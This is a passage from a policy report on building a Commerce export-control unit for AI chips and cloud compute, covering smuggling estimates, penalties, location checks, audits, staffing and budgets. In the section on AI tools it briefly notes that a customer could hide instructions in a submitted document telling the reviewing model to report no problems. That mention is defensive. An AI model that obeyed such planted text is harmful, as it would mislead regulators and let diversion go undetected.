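Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies heavily on pressuring other countries. Commerce will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. Because Commerce can add countries to the rule's license list after consulting only the national security adviser, State's diplomats could first learn of a new restriction when the affected country's ambassador complains. The unit's mandate should require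 consultation with State every time, with a short deadline so that State can't block a restriction by delaying its response.

Pressure can work, particularly on a government that wants more American chips. Singapore at least says it wants to cooperate. After the Megaspeed listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that investigations and talks with American authorities were continuing, and that Singapore did not want companies to use it "as a conduit" to get around American controls. But Singapore helped to inspect Megaspeed and then waited 17 months for Washington to act, so it may be less eager next time.

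The State Department already has a formal role in obtaining assurances from foreign governments, which the unit could adapt. When a license depends on a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use an item, Commerce has five days to ask State to request it, and State has 10 days to contact that government. Commerce must issue the license within five days of receiving the assurance. For a data center, the host government could promise to allow inspections, check tenants' owners against its own registers, and report any new tenant above the compute limit. However, the foreign government has no deadline, and the license-processing clock stops until it responds. The unit should set a deadline for each request and treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

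In return, the United States could offer faster approvals for data centers in host countries whose governments keep these promises. This would give Malaysia a reason to help even after the present threat of sanctions has passed. The reward would also depend on conduct that inspectors can check.

The hardest problem is a customer that takes a refused order to another country. If the unit refuses the robotics company, the company could place the same order with a provider in Norway, which may know nothing about the refusal. The Australia Group, a club of countries that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, has a useful rule for this. Members tell one another when they deny a license, and a member that wants to approve essentially the same sale consults the first country before approving it. A group of countries with large data centers could adopt this rule for compute. The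 State Department would negotiate it, and the unit would send the notices, which would give only the customer's name, its owners and the amount of compute.

The older export-control regimes would be poorly suited to such a rule because they mostly control goods and technology, and the broadest of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. Warren asked whether Commerce was still sending representatives to these regimes and whether BIS employees were free to hold routine talks with trading partners. A smaller group could start with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and one or two Southeast Asian host countries. It would need at least one of those hosts to cover the region where, according to the November rule, much of the diversion is likely to occur.

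## Finding and punishing violations

Suppose the unit clears the robotics company on condition that it doesn't sublet its 20,000 chips, and the company then sublets half of them to a firm in Shenzhen. Someone has to notice the violation, prove it and impose a penalty larger than what the company earned from the sublease. BIS already does this for exports, and the unit would probably start with the same methods.

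### From a signal to a penalty

A case often starts when two records don't match. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, with sending Nvidia chips to China without a license. Export records listed at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million. For the robotics company, the mismatch might be between its stated purpose and data going to a tenant the provider had never heard of. Cases also start with tips from employees, competitors and banks, and some companies report their own violations because BIS then reduces the penalty.

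The next step for exported goods is usually an end-use check, in which an American official visits the buyer, either before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. The official has no police powers abroad. Under a 2022 policy, BIS can put a company on a warning list if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and can start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days.

Inspectors who get into a building can still be deceived. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House Science Committee cites a press investigation which found that smugglers had disguised other servers as the ones inspectors expected to see.

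If BIS still suspects a violation, it can subpoena records, and its agents can ask a court for a search warrant. BIS can then bring a civil case, where it has to prove only that the violation happened, even if it was a mistake. Prosecutors can instead bring a criminal case, but they have to prove that the defendant broke the law willfully.

Under ECRA, the maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports, which may hurt it more than a fine. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, roughly twice the value of the goods, over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker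 SMIC.

| Who | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| BIS export control officers at embassies | Visit foreign buyers | The host government has to agree |
| BIS special agents | Serve subpoenas, carry out searches, work undercover, arrest suspects | Only for laws they already enforce |
| Customs officers | Stop, search and seize shipments | A cloud rental gives them nothing to stop |
| Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement | Settle civil cases, and cut a company off from American exports for up to 180 days, renewable, without a prior hearing | An emergency cut-off requires an imminent violation |
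| Administrative law judge | Hear contested civil cases | The Under Secretary can change the result |
| Justice Department prosecutors | Use grand juries, bring charges, agree pleas | They have to prove willfulness |

The emergency-powers law sets nearly the same maximum penalties, which would apply to a provider that broke an identity rule under the 2021 cloud order. But it's unclear what "twice the transaction" means when the offense is a missing report. If the whole $115 million rental counted, the maximum would be $230 million. If a court decided that the missing report had no value of its own, the maximum would be about $378,000, or 0.3% of the contract. The unit could avoid this uncertainty by writing the rule as a ban on serving a customer before the checks are complete, so that the rental itself is the violation.

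### How many chips get through

BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, according to GAO. These covered everything the bureau controls, including firearms and satellite parts, so they were not all visits to data centers. Export Enforcement had 247 funded positions in 2024, including analysts as well as agents, and about 9% of positions across the bureau were vacant. Checks had grown by 46% in a decade and enforcement positions by 44% over 11 years, so the number of checks per position was about the same as in 2013, when there was little or no AI chip smuggling.

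Staffing is even thinner abroad. As recently as 2025, BIS had about a dozen export control officers overseas, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Estimates of AI chip smuggling to China are very uncertain. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of the evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Black-market sellers have an incentive to exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may list the same chips.

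Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher figure. It estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. H100-equivalents compare a chip's peak speed with an H100's, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method.

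Indictments and press reports had already documented nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. That was about a quarter of the compute China got legally or made itself, which implies a legal total of roughly 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of China's compute at the low end, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. Even a fifth is enough to matter for policy. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) relays a mid-2025 *Financial Times* finding that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled in three months.

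### The criminal cases

Two cases are much bigger than the one in El Monte. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The group had falsified paperwork about what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the funding to China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The Justice Department announced this crackdown hours before Trump approved H200 sales to China.

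In the other case, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a major server maker, in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. They charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Prosecutors allege that the group used dummy servers to mislead inspectors, so site visits presumably didn't expose the scheme. There appears to be no verdict yet.

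At an illustrative $30,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $20 billion. The Texas and Super Micro cases together come to about 13% of that, if prosecutors can prove the whole amount. The comparison makes enforcement look slightly more effective than it is, because Epoch AI used indictments as evidence and an unknown part of the trade never reaches a court. Allen's testimony also mentions eight smuggling networks that each gave journalists evidence in mid-2024 of completed deals above $100 million.

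These prosecutions also came after the chips had shipped, and imprisoning the offenders doesn't recover them. In the robotics company's case, the unit could have the tenant's access cut off the same day and leave any dispute over the fine for later.

### The warning from banking

Few American banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985 because regulators did not enforce them, as Egan and Heim recount from a legal history. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry, and customers became more evasive.

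The bank had pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks, so the penalty was about 0.04% of the unreported money. Other banks can hardly have feared a penalty that small. They were probably more worried by the prospect of a criminal conviction, the terrible publicity and the thought that they might be next. Congress also held hearings and made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, so the penalty alone can't explain the whole change.

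This history is good evidence that a reporting duty can fail if nobody checks compliance, but weaker evidence that one fine would make compute providers comply. Banks only had to check whether a deposit passed $10,000, while a compute provider also has to judge whether a customer's funding or connections look suspicious. If the unit fined honest misjudgments, providers would protect themselves by reporting almost everyone.

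The number of companies also matters. Thousands of banks had to hear about the Boston case before they changed their behavior, but the unit could call the compliance chiefs of the five largest compute providers in a morning. Smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, are probably more like the banks of 1972, because they have fewer compliance staff and less reputation to lose than the largest providers.

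Egan and Heim recommend serious penalties for deliberate violations and coaching for everyone else. The unit could fine providers from the first year for violations that take no judgment to identify, such as serving a listed company or not reporting a customer that crossed the threshold. For judgment calls, it could give providers a year of written feedback instead.

### Paying for tips

Insiders, such as an employee who orders false labels or notices that a data center's servers were never unboxed, often know about a diversion long before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a reward program at BIS. It would also protect whistleblowers, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The bill passed the Senate unanimously, according to a May announcement from the Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of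 American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and Congress Docket lists the House as the next step.

The Securities and Exchange Commission runs the best-known American whistleblower reward program. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million, which is enough to persuade someone to risk their career by reporting a violation.

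Rewarding whistleblowers with a percentage of the fine works badly against smugglers, though, because a shell company with no money can't pay a fine and the whistleblower would get nothing. Congress could let BIS pay a fixed reward from a fund instead, perhaps $100,000 for a tip that leads agents to a large shipment. Employees in Malaysia or Singapore would also need a safe way to report, because American law can't easily protect them from a local employer.

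Companies complain that rewards attract malicious tips and encourage employees to skip the internal compliance office. The unit could reduce both problems by paying only for original information that leads to a penalty or seizure, and by not penalizing employees who report internally first. It would still need analysts to read the bad tips, but that is probably a small expense for a program concerned with a few hundred large customers.

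### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by voice vote in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The annual defense bill now includes new chip-tracking duties, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it when the article was published. A former White House official told the reporters that the bill would also make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips, so it may close the cloud gap even without the separate Remote Access Security Act.

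Earlier versions of the Chip Security Act did not strictly require location tracking. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four kinds of mechanism: on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, location checks through a trusted server, and others that Commerce may choose. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with audits alone. The March version gave Commerce a year to impose the requirement. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says that chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion.

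Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, which a data center could prepare for. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because a smuggler who learns the inspection date a month ahead could use that time to borrow servers.

Random visits needn't be expensive, because the inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a large data center is missing 10% of its servers, checking 29 chosen at random will find at least one gap about 95% of the time:

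$$1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 0.95$$

If only 5% are missing, the inspector needs to check 59 chips for the same confidence. The inspector should choose the serial numbers on arrival and verify each chip's identity electronically, because a label is easy to copy.

A chip's location can be checked electronically by timing its exchange of signals with a trusted server. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). They never put this in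 writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

Security is the more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required features could compromise the systems the chips run. An attacker who took over the software that answers location requests might gain some access to thousands of servers at once. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a short policy memo, goes further and says that location verification poses no privacy risk and contains no backdoors, which nobody can promise before chipmakers have written the software.

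The design can limit the damage, however. A location check doesn't need to read a customer's code or data. The software shouldn't be able to switch a chip off or accept other remote commands. The chipmaker could tell BIS only whether a chip is inside its approved region, so the government wouldn't have a live map of every company's data centers. NIST or an outside laboratory should try to break the system before Commerce requires it.

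The campaigners' best argument is that if BIS can check where chips are, it can approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia, where it now has to choose between blocking honest buyers and trusting every buyer. Some technology companies have written to Congress in support of the bill, so industry is less united against it than the association's letter suggests.

Location checks would not catch the robotics company, because they would show its chips in Virginia, where they should be, even while the tenant in Shenzhen used them.

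### Auditing the providers

To find that tenant, the unit would have to audit the provider. A provider with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours to sell in a year. If its records account for only 300 million, the auditor can ask whether the other 138 million were idle and check the answer against the electricity bill, since an idle chip uses much less power than one training a model.

The auditor would then pick a sample of large customers and recheck who owns each company, who pays the invoices, and whether the provider reported what it should have. These checks don't require access to a customer's model. They do expose prices and customer names, so auditors should work under confidentiality rules and should not take jobs with competing providers for a few years.

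Egan and Heim worried that a new regulator would know much less than the companies it supervised, and suggested bringing in outside experts to avoid capture. An auditor that the provider hires directly wants to be hired again, so the unit should assign the auditor and bill the provider. At an assumed $500,000 per audit, ten a year would cost the industry $5 million, less than 5% of the robotics company's single contract. The same bill would be a much greater burden for a small neocloud, so the unit could audit it less often unless something looked wrong.

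The unit could also search hidden online markets for people reselling large amounts of compute, as Egan and Heim proposed. An investigator who found the robotics company's spare capacity for sale there would have good reason to ask for the company's records.

### What Nvidia does on its own

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery and to apply the November remote-access rule worldwide.

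The announcement makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible. It also helps the government before Congress acts, because Nvidia can add a condition to a sales contract much faster than BIS can write a rule. But the requirement covers only some buyers. It wouldn't have applied to Hao Global, which was a Texas company, and the announcement doesn't specify what happens to a neocloud whose chips stop responding to location checks. BIS would want to know within a day or two, because the chips may already be in Shenzhen if Nvidia can investigate privately for three months before reporting the problem.

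Nvidia is also creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. A new head of global intelligence will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Because Congress is scrutinizing Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive, the compliance officer's reporting line to the board is the more valuable safeguard. The unit could strengthen it by requiring companies with such programs to send diversion reports to BIS and the board at the same time, so that no executive can withhold one to protect a sale.

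## How many people the unit needs, and how to hire and keep them

Commerce most recently built a regulator from nothing when it set up OICTS, the BIS office that polices technology from foreign adversaries in American supply chains.

### The OICTS precedent

President Trump signed the order behind OICTS in May 2019, but for more than two years Commerce had no dedicated office to use the legal power it gave. GAO reports that the consulting firm Deloitte gave BIS a study of the office's structure, placement and staffing needs in August 2021. BIS added the office in fiscal 2022, which began that October. Most of the office's money came a year later, when BIS spent $26 million of a $50 million budget increase on OICTS and allocated it 104 positions.

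In January 2025, five years and eight months after the order, the office issued its rule on internet-connected vehicles, its first ban on a whole class of products. Its ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software seven months earlier covered only one company.

Most of this time passed before the office had a proper staff. Congress approved the 2023 money in December 2022, and the vehicle rule was finished about two years later. Two years is therefore a more useful estimate than nearly six for the proposed unit, if it has money and people from the start. It might go faster, since Commerce already published a draft of the customer-identification rule for cloud companies in 2024.

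OICTS is also responsible for the identity rule. GAO notes that the office has to carry out three executive orders, including the 2021 cloud order. By December 2026, the identity rule had already taken longer than the vehicle rule.

OICTS is now poorly equipped to finish the identity rule. About half of its roughly 85 employees left or lost their jobs after Trump returned to office, including the executive director and the deputy, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. That would leave a little over 40 people in an office with 104 positions. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised new OICTS rules on telecom networks, drones, data centers and cars. A year later, Kessler told a House committee that the office was "heavily focused" on the vehicle rule (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He expected its workload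 to stay steady and asked for no increase. If the positions still exist, Commerce could restart work on the identity rule by filling some of them.

### BIS staff and workload

BIS had 403 funded positions in 2013 and 585 in 2024. OICTS received 104 of the 182 new positions and Export Enforcement received 76. Export Administration, the division that handles licenses and writes most of the rules, grew from 217 to 218.

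BIS's licensing work grew much more. It processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53%. Applications per Export Administration position rose from about 114 to about 174. Over the same decade, requests to classify products fell by about 1,900 and reviews of which agency controls a product fell by about 1,000, but together these declines equaled less than a quarter of the increase in license applications.

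The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left by early 2026, and dividing the applications among those who remained gives roughly 170 each, almost the same as in 2023. The comparison is rough because people left at different times and BIS replaced some of them, but it suggests that the division processed fewer applications largely because it had fewer people. The long waits also had other causes.

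Enforcement staff are stretched too. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, and officers at embassies did about 88% of them. With 12 such officers, that is around 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that its field agents carried 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security. (Another page of the same document gives 26 cases, plus 19 leads.)

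BIS wanted 193 more agents to bring that caseload down to between 6 and 10. It had about 150 criminal investigators, so the sum works only at the top of the range:

$$\frac{150 \times 23}{150 + 193} \approx 10$$

Even that assumes the new agents find no new cases, which would be a strange result from more than doubling the number of investigators.

The request for engineers has a clearer mistake. BIS had 33 technical specialists supporting those 150 investigators, which it called a ratio of 1 to 5. It asked for 19 more to keep "a similar personnel ratio", but 52 specialists for 343 investigators is about 1 to 6.6. Keeping the ratio at 1 to 5 would have taken about 36 new specialists instead of 19. These specialists decide whether an item needed a license and testify about it in court, so a shortage of them would delay the new investigators' cases. In its next budget request, BIS asked for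 38 more, which is closer to what its own ratio implies.

With a long-term workforce plan, BIS might have caught this. It last made one in 2016, to cover fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials couldn't tell GAO's auditors what happened to the plan because the employees who had worked on it had left. They also said that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning beyond the annual request. But a volatile budget makes a plan more useful, because managers need to know which jobs to protect when money falls short.

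### A staffing estimate

The unit could start with a simple formula:

$$\text{people} = \frac{\text{sum of (cases per year} \times \text{hours per case)}}{\text{productive hours per person per year}}$$

A full-time federal employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year. After leave, holidays, training and meetings, 1,600 of those hours might remain for casework. All the inputs below are illustrative.

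| Work | Cases per year | Hours per case | Total hours | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 7.5 |
| Licenses | 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 | 15.6 |
| Investigations | 60 | 400 | 24,000 | 15.0 |
| Rules | 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 7.5 |
| Total | | | 73,000 | 45.6 |

The unit needs about 46 people, not counting managers and support staff. This estimate depends heavily on how long each license takes. If the time doubles to 50 hours, the unit needs about 61 people. In 2023, Export Administration handled 174 applications per position, which leaves at most nine hours for each. At that pace, the unit would need only about 36 people. Licenses for data centers with foreign tenants should take longer than the average export license because someone has to trace the tenants' owners, but nobody will know how much longer until BIS has handled a few hundred under the November rule.

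The caseloads above provide a check on the figure of 400 hours per investigation. At that rate, an investigator can take on four new cases a year. If each case stays open for two years, the investigator has eight open at a time, which is in the middle of the range for the FBI and Homeland Security. An investigator with BIS's caseload of 23 would have fewer than 140 hours per case if those cases also stayed open for two years.

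Some weeks will also be busier than average. Three hundred reviews a year is about six a week, which takes 240 hours, slightly more than 7.5 people can work in an average week. If 12 arrive in one week, some will miss a seven-day deadline. The unit should therefore train some licensing staff to help with customer reviews when many orders arrive together.

Adding one manager or support employee for every four of the 46 people doing casework brings the total to 58. Some positions will always be vacant. At the end of fiscal 2024, 18 of OICTS's 104 positions (17%) were vacant, compared with about 6% at Export Administration. If the unit has as much trouble hiring as OICTS did, it will need about 70 positions to keep 58 filled. BIS's 2024 budget works out at about $326,000 per position, including equipment, travel and offices, so 70 positions would cost around $23 million a year.

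The unit doesn't need its full staff on the first day, because few providers will have any customers to report until Commerce finishes the identity rule. A first team of about a dozen, mostly lawyers and engineers, could finish that rule and write the forms while managers recruit the reviewers.

### Whom to hire and what to pay them

Here is one way to divide the 46. The pay limits are for 2026.

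| Role | People | Main work | Likely hiring route | Pay limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data center engineers | 9 | Check chip counts, license conditions and location data | Direct hire | About $197,000 |
| AI researchers | 5 | Set thresholds and tell training from other uses | Loan from a university or nonprofit, or a special-pay position | Home salary, or up to about $253,000 |
| Lawyers | 7 | Draft rules, stop orders and replies to appeals | Excepted service, outside the usual competitive process | About $197,000 |
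| Investigators | 13 | Follow diversion, shell companies and false reports | Transfer from BIS or another agency | Normal pay plus 25% for unscheduled hours, under a separate cap |
| Intelligence analysts | 7 | Trace owners and military ties | Loan from another agency | Home agency's pay |
| Data staff | 5 | Run the reporting portal and add up customers' compute | Direct hire | About $197,000 |

Direct hiring lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants when it has a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. BIS has used it recently. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress gave the bureau $22 million and let it appoint temporary staff outside the competitive process. BIS created 57 temporary positions and later converted 56 of them to fill permanent vacancies by direct hire. The unit could do the same, which would let managers see people's work before offering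 them permanent jobs. But Congress would have to authorize the temporary appointments, and the unit would need permanent positions available when those appointments ended.

AI researchers will be the hardest to hire. The normal federal salary limit is about $197,000, while a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that, mostly in shares. Agencies can pay up to $253,000 for a position that the government formally designates as critical, but the number of such positions is limited, and the pay won't match a good offer from OpenAI. That salary might attract a professor, or someone who has already made money in industry and wants to do public service for a few years.

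Borrowing people may work better. A 1970 law lets agencies take staff on loan from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, and the home employer can keep paying them. Ordinary companies can't lend staff under this law, but the US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office launched in December 2025, works with companies, including Nvidia, on two-year placements. That would be a good way to find an engineer for the reporting portal, but a bad way to fill a job deciding Nvidia's licenses because of the potential conflict of interest.

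Five researchers should be enough. Most cases depend on finding out who owns a company, and a former bank investigator will often be better at that than someone who has trained a language model.

Security clearances may delay hiring more than pay does. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the cybersecurity agency, which is rebuilding after staff cuts in 2025, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September. That is more than four times as many as the unit would employ. Recruits who turned down other jobs may not wait months. The unit should give new staff unclassified work at first, such as checking chip counts and company registers, and recruit analysts from agencies where they already have clearances.

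### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about renting out chips usually work for the companies that do it, and many own shares in them. Federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company where they have arranged a future job. An Nvidia engineer who joined the unit on leave, with a promise of the old job back, therefore couldn't work on Nvidia's cases.

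Exemptions for small holdings generally let officials own up to $15,000 of a public company's shares and still decide a case to which the company is a party. For a general rule that affects a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 in any one affected company. An official with $20,000 of Nvidia stock could therefore help write a chip threshold but couldn't decide Nvidia's license application.

A recruit with $500,000 of Nvidia shares would have to sell most of them to be of much use to the unit. The government can issue a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax if the official reinvests the proceeds in approved funds or Treasury securities. Shares in a private AI developer are harder to deal with because there may be no buyer. Someone who holds a lot of them should work on other companies' cases, or on something like the reporting portal.

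New officials normally stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year. After they leave the government, they may never represent anyone before it in a specific case they worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. Most may still advise a new employer behind the scenes. Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reports that two former prosecutors with years at Justice and Commerce recently opened an export-controls law firm in Washington. Such moves are legal and common, and companies probably comply better when their lawyers understand the rules.

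The unit could add one narrow restriction by barring staff, for one year after they leave, from working for any company whose case they decided in their last year. A longer ban covering the whole industry would be a mistake, because a 35-year-old chip engineer won't join if he or she can't work on chips for several years after leaving.

### What AI tools could take over

AI tools could do a lot of the reading. A reviewer with a 400-page ownership file in Chinese and Malay could use a model to translate it, draw the ownership chart and list the gaps within minutes. Models could also sort public comments on a rule, compare a chip's data sheet with the limits, and flag customers who share a phone number. If these tools cut the work to 20 hours per review, 15 per license, 300 per investigation and 2,000 per rule, the formula would give about 29 people instead of 46.

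Cutting staff in advance would be risky, though, because the same tools let companies write longer applications and many more comments, so the number of cases may rise as the time for each one falls. A customer could also hide instructions in a document that tell the model to report no problems. Reviewers should therefore check the key facts against an original source, and an official should sign every decision.

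Choosing a supplier is also awkward because the unit would regulate possible suppliers such as Google. If the unit used Google's model, Google shouldn't be able to see a rival's customer files. The unit would need a copy of the model running on government computers and a contract that forbids the supplier to keep any data. Classified files would need a separate system.

A sensible trial would give a tool 100 closed cases and compare its findings with what investigators eventually learned. The unit could then let the tool draft clearances for simple cases. Stop orders should come last, because a wrong one could leave thousands of chips idle for days.

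### The departures of 2025 and 2026

In her July letter, Warren wrote that Commerce had lost roughly 20% of its staff, citing a June 2026 report from Congress's auditors. That figure covers the whole department, including the weather service and the Census Bureau. She used it to explain delays at BIS, but she evidently had no figure for BIS itself, since she asked how many people had left the bureau.

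Transport Topics reports, from federal personnel data, that BIS's head count had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. This fits the audit, which found 585 funded positions and 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, or 533 people. A loss of 101 would leave about 430. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, and neither shows how much a particular office lost.

Experience was the greater loss. By April 2026, 10 of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. Nine of the officials who left had been at BIS for at least a decade. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses had left. An office that worked with allies on export policy had no staff left.

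Some of these people would have been hard to replace at any time. Former officials quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* said the bureau was already "one employee deep" in many technologies. Matt Borman, who led the writing of the 2022 controls on Russia, was among those who left. Bill Reinsch, who once helped run export licensing, called him "really indispensable".

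A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blamed leaders' "baseless distrust" of career staff. Each explanation may be true of different people. Timura and Toussaint (2026) were more hopeful in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. They thought the new officials might be more open to fresh ideas, and expected BIS to keep writing simpler rules "by choice or necessity". Simpler rules would certainly help small companies, but the November 2026 rule wasn't simple. BIS did not draft that rule itself, perhaps partly because it had lost its best rule writers, although the quarrel over Megaspeed seems a likelier reason.

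BIS has been rebuilding its staff and wanted 100 more people in place by July 2026. Its enforcement division had 299 positions in the 2026 budget, up from 247 in 2024. Few of the new jobs are in licensing or rule-writing.

The unit would be especially easy to dismantle in its first year, because nearly everyone hired from outside the government would be on probation at once. Most new federal employees serve a probationary period of a year or more, during which the government can dismiss them with little process. In February 2025 agencies fired thousands of probationary employees. Since April 2025, a probationary employee's job also ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. Transferring perhaps a third of the staff from other federal offices would reduce this risk, because most transferred employees would already have finished probation.

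To keep its staff, the unit should let them make routine decisions. Experienced officers won't stay long if the Under Secretary reviews every routine file. The unit should also train at least two people in each technical field, which nine engineers can manage if the unit keeps to four fields. It can offer someone who is about to leave a retention bonus of up to a quarter of their salary. These bonuses are worth paying for one or two key people, but they won't keep anyone who thinks the work is pointless.

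### Budgets

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) budget is growing quickly, mostly to fund enforcement. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from BIS for 2024 and the White House (2026) for later years.

| Fiscal year | Export Administration | Export Enforcement | Management, including OICTS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, approved | 74 | 86 | 31 | 191 |
| 2025, actual | 75 | 91 | 30 | 196 |
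| 2026, estimate | 82 | 122 | 31 | 235 |
| 2027, request | 118 | 301 | 31 | 450 |

The 2027 request would raise BIS's funding by 91.5% while cutting Commerce's overall funding by 12.4%, according to James (2026) in *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. BIS would have 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler said the enforcement division would grow from 299 to 669 positions, with 65 officials overseas, up from 25.

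Export Administration would get $36 million more. According to Kessler's testimony, $20 million of that would go to tariff investigations and $11.7 million to the 38 technical specialists who support enforcement. The government would be much better at catching companies that break the rules, but little would be left for the people who decide licenses or write rules, so companies would not learn much sooner what they are allowed to do.

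In April Lutnick told a House panel that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. In some years they might. Penalties came to about $324 million in 2025, well above the division's cost, but a year earlier they were $16 million, less than a fifth of its cost. One case, against the software company Cadence, brought in $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. The unit's budget shouldn't depend on fines, because it can't count on a case that large every year. Managers who needed fines to cover salaries would also pursue large companies with poor paperwork and neglect smugglers who couldn't pay.

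Congress may not provide the full $450 million. For 2026, the administration asked for $112 million more than BIS received in 2024, and Congress provided $44 million more. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* supports another increase. The money may also arrive late. President Trump signed the 2026 spending law in January, almost four months into the fiscal year, and the stopgap laws that fund agencies until a spending law passes usually forbid them to start anything new. An office that planned to hire in October might have to wait until February.

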